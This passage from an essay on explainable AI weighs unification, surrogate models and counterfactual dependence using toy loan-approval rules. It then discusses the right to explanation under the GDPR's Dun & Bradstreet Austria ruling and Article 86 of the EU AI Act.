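One could accept that deduction needs an extra condition but deny that it must be causal. Philip Kitcher proposed that we explain facts by deriving as many of them as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible. A pattern is an argument with some terms left blank, plus instructions for filling the blanks. Newtonian mechanics does well by this standard because we can derive the motions of planets, projectiles and tides from the same few laws by filling in masses, positions and velocities. The instructions must be strict, because otherwise the pattern "if *P* then *Q*; *P*; therefore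 *Q*" would unify nearly everything.

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya applies these standards to the mammogram classifier. The classifier's derivations follow strict instructions, because only the numbers that encode an image's pixels can fill the blanks. But they cover only breast images and need a huge number of premises about the network's weights. Prasetya concludes that neural networks are not explainable in the unifying sense, even if they are explainable in the deductive one.

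This conclusion depends on how we count patterns. To derive the motions of the planets, we also need each planet's mass, but the masses fill blanks in a pattern instead of adding new ones. If we treat a network's weights the same way, most of the mammogram derivation repeats one pattern: multiply the incoming values by weights, add them up and apply a fixed function. That pattern applies to nearly every neural network, so the derivation would count as highly unifying even though it would not show what in the image mattered.

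Kitcher also thought unification could show why a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain its height. We already explain the sizes of things by how people made them or how they grew, and this works even for objects in the dark, which cast no shadows. If we also derived heights from shadows, we would add a pattern of argument but reach no new conclusions. Similarly, we can explain people's incomes by their jobs whether or not they have a credit score, so we gain nothing by also deriving incomes from scores.

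The strategy fails when two quantities always occur together. The bank's system calculates the score from income and savings, and then the interest rate from the score:

score = 3 × income + 2 × savings

rate = 10 − score / 3.

We could instead derive the rate from income and savings, and then the score from the rate:

rate = 10 − income − ⅔ × savings

score = 3 × (10 − rate).

Each version has two patterns, and we can derive the same scores and rates from either, so unification gives us no reason to prefer one. But overriding the rate doesn't change the score, so only the first version correctly describes what depends on what.

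### False models that aid understanding

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates a complicated one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, we could use it instead. So if explanations have to be true, a surrogate apparently doesn't explain the original model.

Páez responds by giving up the word "explanation". On this view, the goal is to help people understand a model, and a false surrogate can do that if it is "true enough" for their purposes. The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that explanation methods are like idealised models in science, which misrepresent their subjects but still help us understand them. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as if they took up no space.

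Two surrogates for the loan rules show what kind of falsehood matters. If we fit a linear model to Rule B, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0 and giving all four combinations of income and savings equal weight, we get

0.25 + 0.5 × (income is high) + 0.5 × (savings are high).

This surrogate never gives exactly 0 or 1, and it gives the impossible value 1.25 when both features are high. But if we count anything above 0.5 as an approval, it gives the right decision for every form, and so correctly predicts the effect of any change to a form. If incomes and tax bands always match, a surrogate for Rule A that approves everyone in the higher tax band is correct about every real applicant, but it is wrong about what happens when a clerk changes only the tax field or only the income field.

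A surrogate can represent dependence correctly even when its numbers are wrong, and matching the original model on every real case does not guarantee that it does. The ideal gas law works for thin gases because the size of the molecules makes little difference to the pressure, which is itself a claim about dependence. Idealisation is a reason to accept explanations that are not exactly true, but they must still answer what-if questions correctly. Páez's own test of understanding includes this requirement, and Páez wants surrogates to be "causal enough", tolerating spurious correlations more in some contexts than in others.

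The case for dropping the word "explanation" is weaker. Páez argues that a trained network is not a law because its weights are a collection of particular facts with "nothing general" about them. Yet earlier in the same chapter, Páez describes such models as "akin to a law of nature" because they apply to infinitely many inputs. The earlier description seems more accurate, since Rule A's formula determines what decisions hypothetical applicants would get, which a list of past decisions does not.

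Páez also argues that we could never know whether a deduction from a network's weights was true, because many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well. But this only prevents us from inferring the weights from the data, and developers can read them from the saved network file.

### Different purposes and the case for guarantees

Pluralists hold that no single relation makes something an explanation for every purpose. If people want explanations for different reasons, they may need different kinds. Prasetya recommends asking "in what sense are AI systems explainable?" instead of "are AI systems explainable?", and Páez welcomes a variety of methods as long as they help the people who use them.

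A supporter of the dependence thesis can accept much of the pluralist argument. An applicant wants to know what she could change in her life, an auditor wants to know which fields on the form matter, and a developer wants to know which component caused an error. They need different answers because they are asking about different variables, but all three are asking what would make a difference to the outcome. Pluralism conflicts with the dependence thesis only if some purposes call for an explanation that has nothing to do with dependence.

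Entailment without dependence on the feature cited is most likely to be enough when checking safety or legal compliance. Suppose the law requires banks to approve everyone in the higher tax band. Everyone in that band has a high income, and Rule A approves everyone with a high income, so we can prove that Rule A complies. A regulator needs only this proof, even though Rule A never uses the tax field.

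The best reply is that the regulator has learned that the bank complies but not why it approved anyone. Someone who asks why a particular applicant got a loan still needs to hear about her income. This distinction between assurance and explanation seems right, although a follower of Hempel would say that explaining an approval means showing why it was bound to happen.

Many compliance checks do concern dependence, and they need guarantees for that reason. Consider again the bank that approves everyone with a high income and also men with high savings. To test whether it treats women differently, we can compare pairs of forms that differ only in the applicant's sex. There are four such pairs:

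| Income | Savings | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | approve | approve |
| high | low | approve | approve |
| low | high | approve | refuse |
| low | low | refuse | refuse |

Three of the four comparisons show no difference. One pair with different decisions proves that the decision can depend on sex, but to prove that it never does, we have to cover every pair. With 30 two-valued features, there are 2²⁹ pairs (more than 500 million), and a solver's proof can cover them all without trying each one. So even someone who cares only about dependence needs entailment over all inputs, including forms that no real applicant would submit, to prove that a feature has no effect.

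### What European law asks for

European courts and legislators have had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation without first settling what explanation is. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, the company had told a customer that it weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally when calculating her score. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation, and that the main purpose of this right is to enable them to express their point of view and contest the decision. The judges reasoned that the right to contest a decision does not fully protect people who can't understand the reasons for it before they contest it.

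This is close to the first premise of the argument from uses, but the judges did not require information about what would have changed the result. They held that the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the customer understand which of her data it used. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. A short, accurate account of the criteria might therefore be enough without any counterfactual.

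The words "actually applied" do exclude some deductions. If a bank used Rule A but told an applicant that it approves everyone in the higher tax band, its statement would be true and entail her approval, but it would not describe the procedure the bank applied. A surrogate model that reached the same decisions by different steps might fail for the same reason.

It is not always clear which data a system "used". A program that looks up Rule B's decisions in a table reads the education field to find the right row, even though education never affects the decision. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant that it used her education, and she could easily conclude that her education had counted for or against her. Telling her what would have changed the decision would prevent this misunderstanding.

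The judges also required something close to a contrastive explanation in this case. If the Vienna court confirms that the favourable score the company reported to the customer differed from the result behind the refusal, the company must explain the difference.

The full formula may still be useful. The Vienna court's expert wanted the customer to receive it, along with a list of scores the company had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the accuracy of what the company told her. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that if a company thinks the required information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A judge or regulator could therefore receive technical details that would be no use to the customer.

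The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not define "main elements" or mention what would have happened with different data, so either a list of decisive factors or a counterfactual could plausibly satisfy it.

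The right in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A customer refused by a fully automated system can rely on the GDPR, so Article 86 probably matters most when a human official makes the decision using a model's output.

It is unclear whether people can use this right yet. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended rules on timing. But the EU has postponed the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk. That part applies only from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which according to the law firm COBALT include assessing creditworthiness. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the responsible authorities.

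Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers any "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". If being listed there is enough to make a system high-risk, someone refused a loan can already demand an explanation under the Act. If a system counts as high-risk only once the classification rules apply, they have to wait until December 2027.
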